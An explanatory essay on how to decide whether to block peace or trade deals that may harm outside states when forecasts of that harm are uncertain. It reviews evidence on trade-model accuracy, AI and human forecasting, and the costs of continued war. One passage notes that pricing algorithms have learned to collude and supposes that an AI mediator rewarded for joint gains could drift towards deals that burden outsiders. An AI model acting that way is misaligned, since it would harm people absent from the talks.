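# Screening Rules for Two-State Deals When Forecasts of Harm to Outsiders Are Highly Uncertain

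## The decision: two parties, an outsider and an unreliable forecast

A peace treaty or trade agreement between two states often affects people who had no part in negotiating it. A ceasefire on one front can free troops for another, and a tariff cut between two countries can take export orders away from a third. An outsider, or third party, is any state, group or person that is affected by a deal but is not a party to it. Sometimes a person or institution with power over a deal must decide, before it takes effect, whether the likely harm to outsiders is a reason to stop it. A screening rule is a fixed procedure for making that decision from a forecast of the harm. The decision is hard when nobody has established how reliable the forecast is.

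Harm here means harm compared with the no-deal baseline, which is the situation everyone, outsiders included, would be in if the screener blocked the deal. The April 2026 truce between the United States and Iran shows why the baseline matters. US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran seemed to have thought the truce covered Lebanon and that Washington had never promised this, according to NDTV's *Iran's 10-Point Truce Plan Had 3 Versions, 1 Written By 'ChatGPT'*. Israel continued its operations there, reportedly killing 112 people and wounding 837. On Vance's account, Lebanon was an outsider. Those casualties count as a harm of the truce only if Lebanon would have suffered less without it, and Israel might have carried out the same strikes, or heavier ones, if the war with Iran had gone on.

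### AI systems in the drafting of deals

The problem is much older than AI, but it has become more pressing because negotiators and mediators have begun to use AI systems to draft and improve deals, and the uses on record aim to satisfy the negotiating parties. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* reported one example, which Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's special presidential envoy for investment and economic cooperation, described at a Moscow conference on 27 November 2026. He said a negotiator can show a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, read its comments, and then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's stance. Dmitriev did not say whether he had prepared negotiations this way, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, and he warned that leaving everything to AI would be very dangerous. Vance said that the first version of Iran's truce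 proposal was "probably written by ChatGPT", though he offered no evidence in the remarks that NDTV quoted.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has built a more systematic tool for the war in Ukraine. Its researchers used AI to extract 20 negotiating items from peace proposals published since January 2024, as CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains. Experts then scored each item from 0 to 10 on how well it meets a stakeholder's core interests, and again on how willing that stakeholder is to compromise on it. According to a public-radio story carried by WBGO (2025), the team also trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position. In the resulting *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, users assemble a draft agreement from items such as an end to Ukraine's NATO ambitions, the easing of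 Western sanctions, or the use of Ukraine's pipelines to carry Russian gas to Europe. If the draft leaves a stakeholder below its minimum acceptable score, an "Optimize Draft" button highlights items that might fix the problem. CSIS's *Will Trump’s Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, published in November 2025, draws on the wider project to assess a live proposal.

The simulator has scores for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe (the European Union and Britain), but none for Moldova, Georgia or countries that buy grain shipped across the Black Sea. This is partly because of how CSIS sets the minimum scores. It bases each one on the stakeholder's best alternative to an agreement, and treats it as the level below which the stakeholder would probably abandon the talks. This protects parties that can walk out, but the losses of a state outside the talks cannot bring any score below its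 minimum.

An experiment with people has the same feature. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people in the United States each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and a language model, GPT-4o, played the buyer. The two sides argued about a refund, the negative reviews they had posted of each other, and apologies. They had either no mediator, a novice human mediator, or a mediator built on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues by importance, while the buyer's weights were fixed. To score a side, the study multiplied its weight for each issue by how far it got its way on that issue, from 0 to 1, and added the results. The "joint points" of a settlement were the sum of the two sides' scores, and a walk-away counted as zero.

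Hale and Gratch also measured how far the two sides' priorities differed, since a seller who cares most about a bad review and a buyer who cares most about the money have something to trade. Where this potential for trade-offs was high, disputants with the AI mediator earned more joint points than those with a human one, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .056). How often talks collapsed did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its chances to step in, and the human novices did so at 7%, which may explain the difference in points. Trained mediators might well have done better than the novices.

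Joint points count only the outcomes for the buyer and the seller. Suppose the buyer's bad review was accurate, and the buyer agrees to take it down in return for a refund. A seller who minds the review more than the money scores well, and so does the buyer. Shoppers who would have read the review lose a warning, but joint points don't include that loss. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) has the same focus on the parties. It concerns negotiations in which the parties look for mutually beneficial outcomes, and it tested an AI system that prepares each negotiator in private before the joint session.

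### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Collusion, a long-established term in economics and law, has no universal definition, but it generally means "secretive cooperation" between two or more parties at the expense of one or more others (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). The paper's standard example is firms that fix prices and so make consumers pay more. A treaty between two states may be public and lawful, and so lack the secrecy and rule-breaking usually associated with collusion, but it can still shift burdens onto people outside the agreement, as a cartel does.

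Intent is a poor guide to whether this is happening. Hammond and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms can learn to collude even when their developers never meant them to. They cite the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors, which they read as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together. An AI mediator rewarded for joint gains could in principle drift towards settlements that please both parties by leaving somebody else worse off. The jersey experiment did not test for this, but because it is possible, screening for bad motives is not enough, and attention should turn to the deal's effects.

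An important difference between peace deals and cartels is that a peace deal can save lives among the parties even if it injures a neighbour. A price-fixing cartel profits from the people it harms, so society loses little by banning all cartels. Banning every agreement that might hurt an outsider would block many worthwhile ones, so someone has to weigh each deal's benefits against its possible harm to outsiders.

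### Who screens the deal

A mediator, human or AI, works most closely on the text and can act earliest, by dropping a clause or declining to put a proposal forward. The operator of an AI mediator, the organisation that runs it and sets its instructions, can build in such refusals beforehand. Neither the mediator nor the operator can stop two determined states from signing without them. A treaty body, such as a committee that member states create to review one another's agreements, may have the power to forbid a deal or only to examine it and report. A legislature can refuse to ratify or can ratify with reservations, but it answers to the citizens of one of the parties, and outsiders have no vote in its elections.

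The screener has up to four options: clear the deal as it stands, block it, amend it (by changing its terms, staging it or attaching conditions), or publish the forecast and leave the decision to others.

Giving this job to the mediator conflicts with a common view of mediation, summarised by Hale and Gratch, that a mediator should stay neutral and help the parties reach a voluntary settlement without imposing one. A mediator who holds up an agreement to protect an absent third state is no longer neutral about whether the parties agree. Pay can create the opposite bias by giving a mediator a reason to clear nearly every agreement. The human mediators in the jersey experiment could earn a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 that rose with the share of the possible joint gain that the disputants realised, and they got no bonus if either side walked away.

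Working mediators seem unwilling to hand the judgment to software. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop that CSIS and the Doha Forum held with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. It concludes that AI should support work that the mediator controls, and it recommends starting with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios. Such a tool could also forecast harm to outsiders if its builders included them in the scenarios, but a person or an institution would still make the judgment.

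### Deal D

Screening rules can be compared by applying them to an invented deal with round numbers. Deal D brings a gain of 10 units compared with no deal, whether or not it later leads to harm. If it does, an outsider, C, loses 40 units. D could be a ceasefire, and C a neighbouring state that one of the parties may threaten once its army is free. The forecasters' best single estimate of the probability of harm (the point forecast) is 0.15, but the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.40 (the forecast range).

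Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. D has only one possible harm, so its expected harm is 0.15 × 40 = 6 units at the point forecast and runs from 2 to 16 across the forecast range. Clearing and blocking are equally good when the expected harm equals the gain, or 40 × p = 10, so the break-even probability is p = 10/40 = 0.25.

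| Probability that C is harmed | Expected harm | Gain minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (bottom of the range) | 2 | +8 |
| 0.15 (point forecast) | 6 | +4 |
| 0.25 (break-even) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.40 (top of the range) | 16 | −6 |

The units are a considerable simplification, because real deals involve deaths, territory and income, and no agreed scale converts one into another. The example also assumes that D has a certain gain, a single outsider and a single possible size of loss, but a real forecaster would be unsure of all three. The arithmetic treats a one-unit loss to C as cancelling a one-unit gain to someone else. Some people will reject that because C never consented to the gamble. If the screener counts C's losses double, the break-even probability falls to 10/80 = 0.125, and the deal fails even on the point forecast.

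A screener can make two mistakes about D. A false block stops the deal when it would have done more good than harm, which forgoes a gain of 10 units. A false clearance lets the deal through when it does more harm than good. If C is harmed, the loss of 40 outweighs the gain of 10, leaving the world 30 units worse off than with no deal. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p and clearing is a mistake with probability p, so the two policies have equal expected losses when 10 × (1 − p) = 30 × p. This gives p = 0.25, the same break-even point as before.

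Both terms describe outcomes, so a sensible decision can still turn out to be an error. The screener has the same forecast for deal D whether the true probability of harm is 0.05 or 0.40. If it clears a hundred deals exactly like D and the true probability is 0.05, about five will be false clearances, and the hundred together will bring a net gain of about 800 units. If the probability is 0.40, about forty will be false clearances, and the net loss will be about 600 units.

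### Risk and ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) drew the distinction that matters here, between risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes can be measured, and what he called true uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk when it spins a fair roulette wheel. True uncertainty is now usually called ambiguity, after the work of Daniel Ellsberg.

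Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people treat known and unknown odds differently. In one of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known one-in-three chance, than on black. When offered a bet on two colours, the same people tend to prefer "black or yellow", which has a known two-in-three chance, to "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if red is more likely than black, and the second if black is more likely than red, so no single set of probabilities can explain both.

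The central question is whether such choices are mistakes. The axioms in Ellsberg's title are those of the statistician Leonard Savage, and anyone who obeys them acts as if every event had a definite probability, even when there is little evidence. On Savage's view, a screener who is unsure about D should settle on a number and use it. Ellsberg replied that people who break the axioms in this way do so deliberately and consistently, and that a simple decision rule can describe what they do. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati 2024) surveys the large experimental and theoretical literature that the dispute produced.

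If D were a case of risk, with a known probability of 0.15, a screener who compared expected harm with the gain would clear it, since 6 is less than 10. But D is a case of ambiguity, because the evidence rules out neither 0.15 nor 0.30 and gives the screener no reason to think 0.15 more likely. The screener could give every value in the forecast range equal weight. The average probability would then be 0.225, the expected harm would be 9, and the deal would pass by one unit. Putting slightly more weight on the upper end would make the deal fail, and the evidence does not establish which weights are right.

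The decision is this difficult only because the break-even probability of 0.25 lies inside the range. If the evidence had confined the probability to between 0.05 and 0.20, expected harm would have been below the gain across the whole range. It would have exceeded the gain if the range had been 0.30 to 0.40. The decision therefore depends heavily on how wide the range must be to reflect the uncertainty, which depends on how accurate similar forecasts have been.

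## How accurate forecasts of harm to outsiders have been

To forecast harm to an outsider, analysts first model what the deal will change, such as which tariffs will fall and by how much, or which troops will leave which front. They then estimate what would happen to the outsider without the deal, trace the deal's effects step by step to the outsider, and put a range around the result.

Forecasts can go wrong at the first step because a deal in practice differs from the deal on paper. Some ceasefires collapse, and some tariff cuts matter less than the regulations that exporters still face. Forecasters can also misjudge what would happen without the deal. Suppose they put the chance of an attack on C at 25% if deal D goes ahead and 10% if it does not, so that D adds 15 points of risk. If the first figure is five points too low and the second five points too high, D actually adds 25 points,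 which equals its break-even probability.

Errors in the chain of effects multiply. Suppose D harms C only if the ceasefire lasts long enough to free an army, the government then moves that army to C's border, and the army then attacks. If each step has a probability of 0.53 given the previous one, the probability of harm is 0.53³, or about 0.15. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.37 to 0.74 for each step, the product can lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40, which is D's whole forecast range. Reaching either extreme requires all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction, which a single misjudgement of the government's intentions could cause.

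Forecasters often produce the final range by rerunning a model with higher and lower inputs. This range shows how much the result depends on the inputs if the model is right, but it doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong. The best evidence on that chance is the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and economists have compared past trade forecasts with what happened.

### What the trade models predicted for NAFTA

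Since the 1980s, the standard tool for forecasting the effects of a trade deal has been the applied general equilibrium model, a simulation of whole economies in which households spend, industries buy from one another and governments collect tariffs. The modeller sets the parameters so that the model exactly reproduces the data from a chosen base year, then cuts a tariff in the model and solves for the new prices and quantities to get the forecast. The exact fit to the base year is not evidence that the forecast is accurate, because the modeller chose the parameters to produce that fit.

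Forecasts of harm to outsiders depend heavily on the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between versions of a product from different countries. Modellers cannot estimate it from one year's data, so they usually borrow estimates from other research, which may cover a different setting. Suppose country A drops a 10% tariff on steel from B but keeps it on steel from C, the outsider. If producers' pre-tariff prices do not change, A's purchases from B relative to its purchases from C grow by a factor of 1.1 raised to the power of the elasticity. That is a rise of 33% if the elasticity is 3 and 114% if it is 8.

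The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico was a good test of forecasts because economists had published so many before it took effect in 1994. *Improving the Analysis of Trade Policy* (Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, 2018) reports that ten of the twelve studies at a 1992 US International Trade Commission conference used general equilibrium models. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) compared the predictions of three of the most prominent models with the trade that followed. The models had "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade within North America and failed to predict much of the difference between sectors.

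Kehoe's *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* gives figures for one of the three models, Horacio Sobarzo's. They cover Mexico's imports from its two partners in 21 industries, measured relative to Mexican GDP. The last column comes from a much simpler method that Kehoe and his co-authors devised after the event, using the share of little-traded products in each industry.

| Industry | Actual change, 1989–2009 (%) | Sobarzo's model (%) | Least-traded-products method (%) |
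|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 218.5 | −2.7 | 115.9 |
| Food | 128.8 | −5.0 | 94.7 |
| Metal products | 94.8 | 9.5 | 90.9 |
| Wood | 2.9 | 11.7 | 65.6 |
| Petroleum | −71.2 | −6.8 | 68.1 |

In the median industry, imports grew by 94.8%, while the median prediction from Sobarzo's model was 4.2%. The model predicted that imports would fall in nine industries, but they rose in eight of them. The correlation between predicted and actual changes, weighted by industry size, was −0.12, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 would mean none. Part of the gap is due to other changes in these economies over the twenty years. Those changes also make the baseline hard to estimate, even after a deal has taken effect.

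An error in the size of a loss can matter more to a screener than an error in its probability. If a model estimated C's loss at 4 units when the true loss was 40, deal D would pass whatever the probability of harm, because even a certain loss of 4 would be smaller than the gain of 10.

### Later agreements, and a more favourable test

The NAFTA models were early ones, so their failure might be weak evidence about current practice. Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, therefore tested the model and database of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), which policy institutions use widely. They chose four agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2008: US–Australia, US–Chile, China–Chile and China–New Zealand. For each, they set the tariffs between the partners to zero in the model and compared the predicted growth of each industry's exports with the actual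 growth from 2002 to 2015.

Four agreements give eight export flows, one in each direction for each agreement. The correlations between forecast and actual growth by industry ranged from −0.36 for China's exports to New Zealand to 0.27 for US exports to Australia, with an average of −0.00. On average, the model's forecasts did not help predict which industries would grow most.

The least-traded-products method did better on all eight flows, with an average correlation of 0.49. It ranks the products that one country sells to another by value and picks out the smallest ones that together make up 10% of the trade. In China's exports to New Zealand, about 4,600 products made up that 10%, and some 590 made up the rest. The method then predicts that industries with a large share of these least-traded products will grow fastest. Kehoe and colleagues, in their 2018 summary for general readers, label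 the 0.49 as the result of a modified general equilibrium model. In the original paper, it is only the correlation between an industry's share of least-traded products and its actual growth, calculated without a model of the economy. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in growth between industries, and for Chile's exports to China the correlation was just 0.07.

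Kehoe and colleagues doubt that the basic structure of the models caused the errors, partly because a similar model predicted the effects of a Spanish tax reform well once they added a drought and a fall in the oil price. They suspect the elasticities, which ignore how much of an industry's trade is in little-traded products, and the assumption that a trade deal only cuts tariffs. Their test also has the weakness that it held tariffs with all other countries fixed, though many of these states signed further agreements in the same years.

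Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), economists at the US International Trade Commission, report a more favourable result in a preliminary draft, *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*. They ran newer models on data from around 1990 to test how well the models would have predicted NAFTA's effects. A model that allows for differences in productivity between producers predicted that trade within the bloc would grow by 25.9% as a share of the three countries' total trade, and it grew by 26.1%. Across 32 combinations of industry and country pair, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.95 for this model and 0.90 for the GTAP model with every elasticity set to 8.

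These numbers are hard to reconcile with an average of zero, but the two tests measured different things. Fox and colleagues looked at changes in each partner's share of imports, which removes growth common to all suppliers, and they pooled several country pairs. They left out of the 32 trade between Canada and Mexico, for which every model made large errors. They also knew the outcome. With every elasticity set to 3, the GTAP model fell well short on all flows, and a forecaster in 1992 would have had to choose between 3 and 8 without knowing what happened. Because they lacked earlier figures, they used estimates of non-tariff barriers from 1999–2001, after NAFTA had begun. The draft is good evidence that this kind of model can describe what NAFTA did, but weaker evidence that a screener could have relied on one beforehand.

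### Trade diversion and the countries left out

All these tests concern trade between the partners. The usual harm to outsiders from a trade deal is trade diversion, in which buyers switch from an outsider to a partner because the deal has made the partner's goods artificially cheaper. Suppose C sells steel at 100 a tonne and B at 105, and A charges both a 10% tariff. Buyers in A would pay 110 for C's steel or 115.50 for B's, so they choose C. If A drops the tariff for B alone, B's steel costs them 105 and they switch, even though C is still the cheaper producer.

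Economists disagree about how much trade these agreements divert from outsiders. *Modeling Heterogeneous Direct and Third-Country Effects of the Trade Policy Network* (Fernández-Amador and Garcés, 2025) estimates that agreements signed from 1970 to 2017 directly created 38% more trade on average and diverted 11%. The indirect effects of any single agreement were small compared with its direct ones, but they added up as the number of agreements grew. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper range from finding that diversion is not a major concern to finding that it is about as large as the trade created. Outsiders may even sell more than before if the partners simplify their rules for all exporters or settle on a common standard.

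These are estimates of what past agreements did, not forecasts made in advance and later checked. The tests of forecasts barely cover outsiders. Kehoe and colleagues merged every country outside each agreement into a single "rest of world" and scored only the partners' exports to each other. The draft by Fox and colleagues tests forecasts for outsiders indirectly, because a correct forecast of the share of trade that stays inside NAFTA is also a correct forecast of the share left for everyone else. But it does not show which outsiders bear the loss. If the rest of the world sells 1,000 units to the bloc and C sells 20 of them, C could lose half its sales while the total fell by only 1%.

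### Forecasts of violence

A trade model can start from a tariff schedule, but forecasts of armed conflict rely heavily on recent patterns of fighting, which a new peace deal is meant to break. VIEWS, an early-warning project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, held a prediction challenge in 2023/24 in which teams had to forecast deaths in armed conflict as probability distributions. The organisers could therefore score the stated uncertainty as well as the central estimate, and in this respect the challenge came close to what a screener needs.

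The obvious check on forecast ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A set of 90% ranges should contain about 90% of outcomes. Conflict forecasts can pass this check without predicting any wars, because most countries have few or no battle deaths in most months. If a forecaster gives each of 100 countries a 90% range of 0 to 5 deaths, and 90 stay peaceful while 10 are at war, the ranges have exactly the right coverage but miss every war. A screener worried about an attack on C therefore needs to know how the ranges did where violence broke out or spread. The VIEWS forecasts were also of deaths under whatever policies governments went on to adopt, so even excellent scores would not show how well anyone can forecast the difference a deal makes.

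### AI systems and superforecasters

For one-off political events, the alternative to a statistical model is judgement, and the best-documented human judges are superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them. Half of its questions come from data series, including counts of conflict events, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. Answers are scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (the Brier score), adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Before that adjustment, a forecast of 0.15 receives a penalty of 0.0225 if the event does not happen and 0.7225 if it does.

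In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the margins of error overlap, which fits parity better than an AI lead.

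Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the human baseline. The firm sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but it gave a specific reason. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The paper also cited an earlier finding by the Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

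In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices that the forecasters had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on the benchmark's index when given the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would earn by answering "50%" every time.

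This matters more for deals than who is ahead, because a screener asking about C will rarely have a market price to start from. The 51.5 shows that a score earned with a price in the prompt can be a poor guide to performance without one. It doesn't estimate what the best AI can do without a price, because the baseline models are much weaker than the leading systems.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) suggest a more modest use for language models, which is to supplement existing forecasts. They asked four open-weight models for forecasts on 4,974 questions without letting them search for information. The best model's error was about 25% higher than the error of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. But a weighted combination of the models' answers and the existing forecasts had 3.35% less error than the existing forecasts alone.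 The models added less when they had seen the existing forecast first, which suggests that a screener should collect AI and expert forecasts separately before combining them.

The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no result seems to have appeared by early December. Other contests point to a near tie between AI and human forecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). On ordinary forecasting questions, a screener can therefore now get AI forecasts that are roughly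 as accurate as the best available human ones, for much less money.

### Why this skill may not carry over to deals

The forecast for deal D must cover what will happen to C over five years if the parties sign. Most tournament questions resolve within weeks or months, and accuracy falls as the forecast period lengthens. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the Hindustan Times article describes, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Five years is about six times as long as 300 days. A forecast made now would resolve in late 2031, when the AI system behind it will be long obsolete. Developers can test a system sooner by restricting it to old information and asking about later events, but they must make sure that it did not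 learn the outcomes in training.

Forecasters with good average records can also nearly all err in the same direction on a particular subject, and averaging their forecasts does not remove the shared error. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an account of conversations with researchers at the Institute, reports that human and AI forecasters with excellent records elsewhere have underestimated AI progress year after year, perhaps because they start from historical base rates. All three NAFTA models that Kehoe tested likewise predicted too little trade.

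The question is also harder to forecast because it is conditional, meaning it asks how likely one event is if another happens. About a year before that account appeared, the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a screener, because the circumstances that lead states to sign a deal may also affect what happens next. Suppose the party that might attack C is equally likely to have a weak army or a strong one, and that weakness makes it keener to sign:

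| Army | Chance of signing | Chance of attack without the deal | Chance of attack with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The deal raises C's risk of attack by 10 percentage points whether the army is weak or strong. But the army is weak in 80% of cases where the deal is signed, so the chance of an attack given a signature is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.26. When the deal isn't signed, the army is strong in 80% of cases, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34. A screener who compared these two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the deal lowers C's risk by 8 points.

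The remedy is to forecast separately for a weak army and a strong one, so that similar cases are compared. Real deals have many such background factors, and ten factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a panel of people to forecast, but an AI system could do it. Astral Codex Ten mentions a company that already tries something similar, though nobody has published a test of how well it works. The Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows in both versions.

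If the parties sign D, observers eventually learn whether C was harmed, and they can score the forecast of harm with the deal. They never see what harm C would have suffered without D, so the harm that D itself caused remains an estimate. If the screener blocks D, no one can ever score the forecast of what would have happened had it been signed. Prediction markets have the same problem with conditional bets, and they refund the stakes when the condition is not met.

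Blocking also distorts the record of forecasts and outcomes over many deals. A screener who blocks deals like D whenever the forecast probability of harm exceeds 0.25 will see outcomes only for forecasts of 0.25 or less. Those forecasts may be accurate while the higher ones are badly exaggerated, and the screener would then keep blocking harmless deals without seeing any sign of the error.

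## What each kind of mistake costs

A screener who cannot establish how accurate a forecast is can still estimate how much harm a wrong decision would do. In deal D, a false block does 10 units of harm and a false clearance does 30. No such figures exist for real deals, but researchers have measured some of the harm done by continued war and have studied deals that harmed people who had no part in the talks.

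### Continued war, for the parties and their neighbours

When a screener wrongly blocks a peace deal, people go on dying in the war. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly count (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, or nearly 8,000 a month. A news release from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which uses the same data, gives a total of 245,000, up from 188,000 in 2024. The online summary of the underlying report, Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), puts the total at more than 255,000.

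A peace deal would not have prevented all of these deaths. About 76,500 people died in one-sided attacks on civilians, most of them in Sudan, and a ceasefire between two armies does not necessarily stop massacres.

War also reduces output in the country where it is fought, by about 3% at the start and about 7% within five years, and the damage is still visible a decade later, according to the IMF's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026). These estimates count losses from the start of a war. A deal that ends a war in its fourth year cannot undo the losses of the first three, so a screener should count only the further damage that peace would prevent.

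Some of the damage falls on countries that are not fighting. Abdel-Latif, David and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes Across Borders*, studied 37 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 2000 to 2022. They scored the intensity of conflict in each country from its violent incidents and deaths. To measure a country's exposure to foreign conflict, they added up the scores of all the other countries, giving nearer ones more weight. They estimated how a country's economy changed after its exposure rose, controlling for conflict at home and for world oil prices and interest rates.

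A rise in exposure of one standard deviation, a conventional measure of a typical change, was associated with a 0.5% fall in output that lasted three years. Public debt rose by 2% of GDP in the first year. Countries with ineffective governments lost close to 1.2% of output and those with little room in their budgets lost about 3%, while better-placed countries lost little. War may not have caused all of this. For example, a drought could set off fighting in one country and ruin harvests in a neighboring one, which would look like a spillover in the data.

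Even so, the study is good evidence that a screener who blocks a peace deal to protect one outsider may hurt others. Suppose ending the war in deal D also spared other neighbours 2 units of damage not counted in the original gain of 10. The loss from a false block would then be 12 units and the loss from a false clearance 28, so the break-even probability would rise from 0.25 to 12/40 = 0.30.

### Deals that would have failed anyway

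Blocking a peace deal does much less harm if the deal would soon have collapsed. Estimates of how often this happens range from one in four to nearly four in ten. Stowe's *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds*, a university news release about research by the political scientist Madhav Joshi, reports that nearly four in ten peace agreements of the past 50 years failed within five years of signing. According to the University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure*, one third of conflicts within states recur within five years of an accord. Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, found that one in four comprehensive agreements failed to keep the peace among those who signed them.

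These figures differ largely because they measure different things. An agreement can fail without a return to war, as when a new government drops its commitments, so a count of failed agreements may well exceed a count of renewed conflicts. Quinn and Sharif left out narrower deals and counted only fighting between signatories, so they treat an agreement as a success even if a group that never signed goes on killing people. Their failure rate is the lowest, probably because of this narrower definition, since they also included fighting that resumed more than five years after signing, which would tend to raise the rate.

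A screener should match the rate to the type of deal, using a higher one for a bare ceasefire than for a comprehensive settlement. But the Birmingham and Quinn and Sharif figures are for civil wars, and a deal between two states may be more durable or less so.

The gain of 10 units in deal D makes most sense as an average that already allows for failure. Suppose the peace would be worth 15 units if it held and nothing if it collapsed:

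| Chance that the deal collapses | Expected gain | Break-even probability of harm to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (failure ignored) | 15 | 0.375 |
| 1 in 4 | 11.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 4 in 10 | 9 | 0.225 |

Switching among the three published rates changes the break-even probability by less than 0.06, which is small compared with D's forecast range of 0.05 to 0.40. Ignoring failure altogether is a more serious error. The forecast of harm must also allow for collapse, as D's forecast of 0.15 already does.

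Treating a collapsed deal as worthless is somewhat too pessimistic. Quinn and Sharif report that most countries where fighting resumed were at peace again within a year. The chance of collapse also depends on what happens after signing. Joshi followed 578 commitments in Colombia's 2016 peace accord until April 2023 and found that the government carried out more of them where foreign partners were closely involved.

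### The FARC ceasefire in Colombia

Some of the best evidence of harm to people outside a deal also comes from Colombia. On 20 December 2014 the country's largest guerrilla group, the FARC, declared a permanent ceasefire during peace talks with the government. It pulled its fighters back to remote areas, and its attacks fell by 98%. The government largely failed to take control of the land the FARC had left, and armed groups that had no part in the talks moved in. These were the National Liberation Army (ELN), which is another guerrilla group, and criminal bands descended from right-wing paramilitaries.

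*Killing Social Leaders for Territorial Control* (Prem, Rivera and colleagues, 2019) examines how this affected community leaders, such as members of village councils, indigenous representatives and trade unionists. These leaders organise their neighbours and press the state for services, so they are an obstacle to an armed group that wants to run a district. The study uses a human-rights organisation's record of killings in 1,069 municipalities between 2011 and 2017.

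A simple comparison of killings before and after the ceasefire would also pick up anything else that changed in Colombia at the time. Prem and colleagues therefore made three comparisons at once (a triple-difference design). They compared the periods before and after the ceasefire, places with and without an earlier FARC presence, and places more and less exposed to other armed groups in or near them. If the ceasefire had opened territory to rivals, killings should have risen where the FARC had been present and rivals were close by, and the results fit this:

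| | Exposed to other armed groups | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FARC present before the ceasefire | Killings rose | No significant change |
| FARC not present | Killings fell | Comparison group |

In former FARC areas, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure to other groups added 0.11 killings per 100,000 inhabitants every half-year, enough to double the average rate before the ceasefire. The effect was greater where courts were inefficient and where displaced peasants had begun legal claims to recover their land.

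The doubling does not apply to the whole country. Killings fell in exposed places that the FARC had not held, which suggests that armed groups shifted some of their violence between areas. Total recorded killings across the municipalities rose from about 31 per half-year before the ceasefire to 40 afterwards. That is roughly 50 more deaths over the three years to the end of 2017 than at the earlier rate, and the ceasefire may not have caused all of them.

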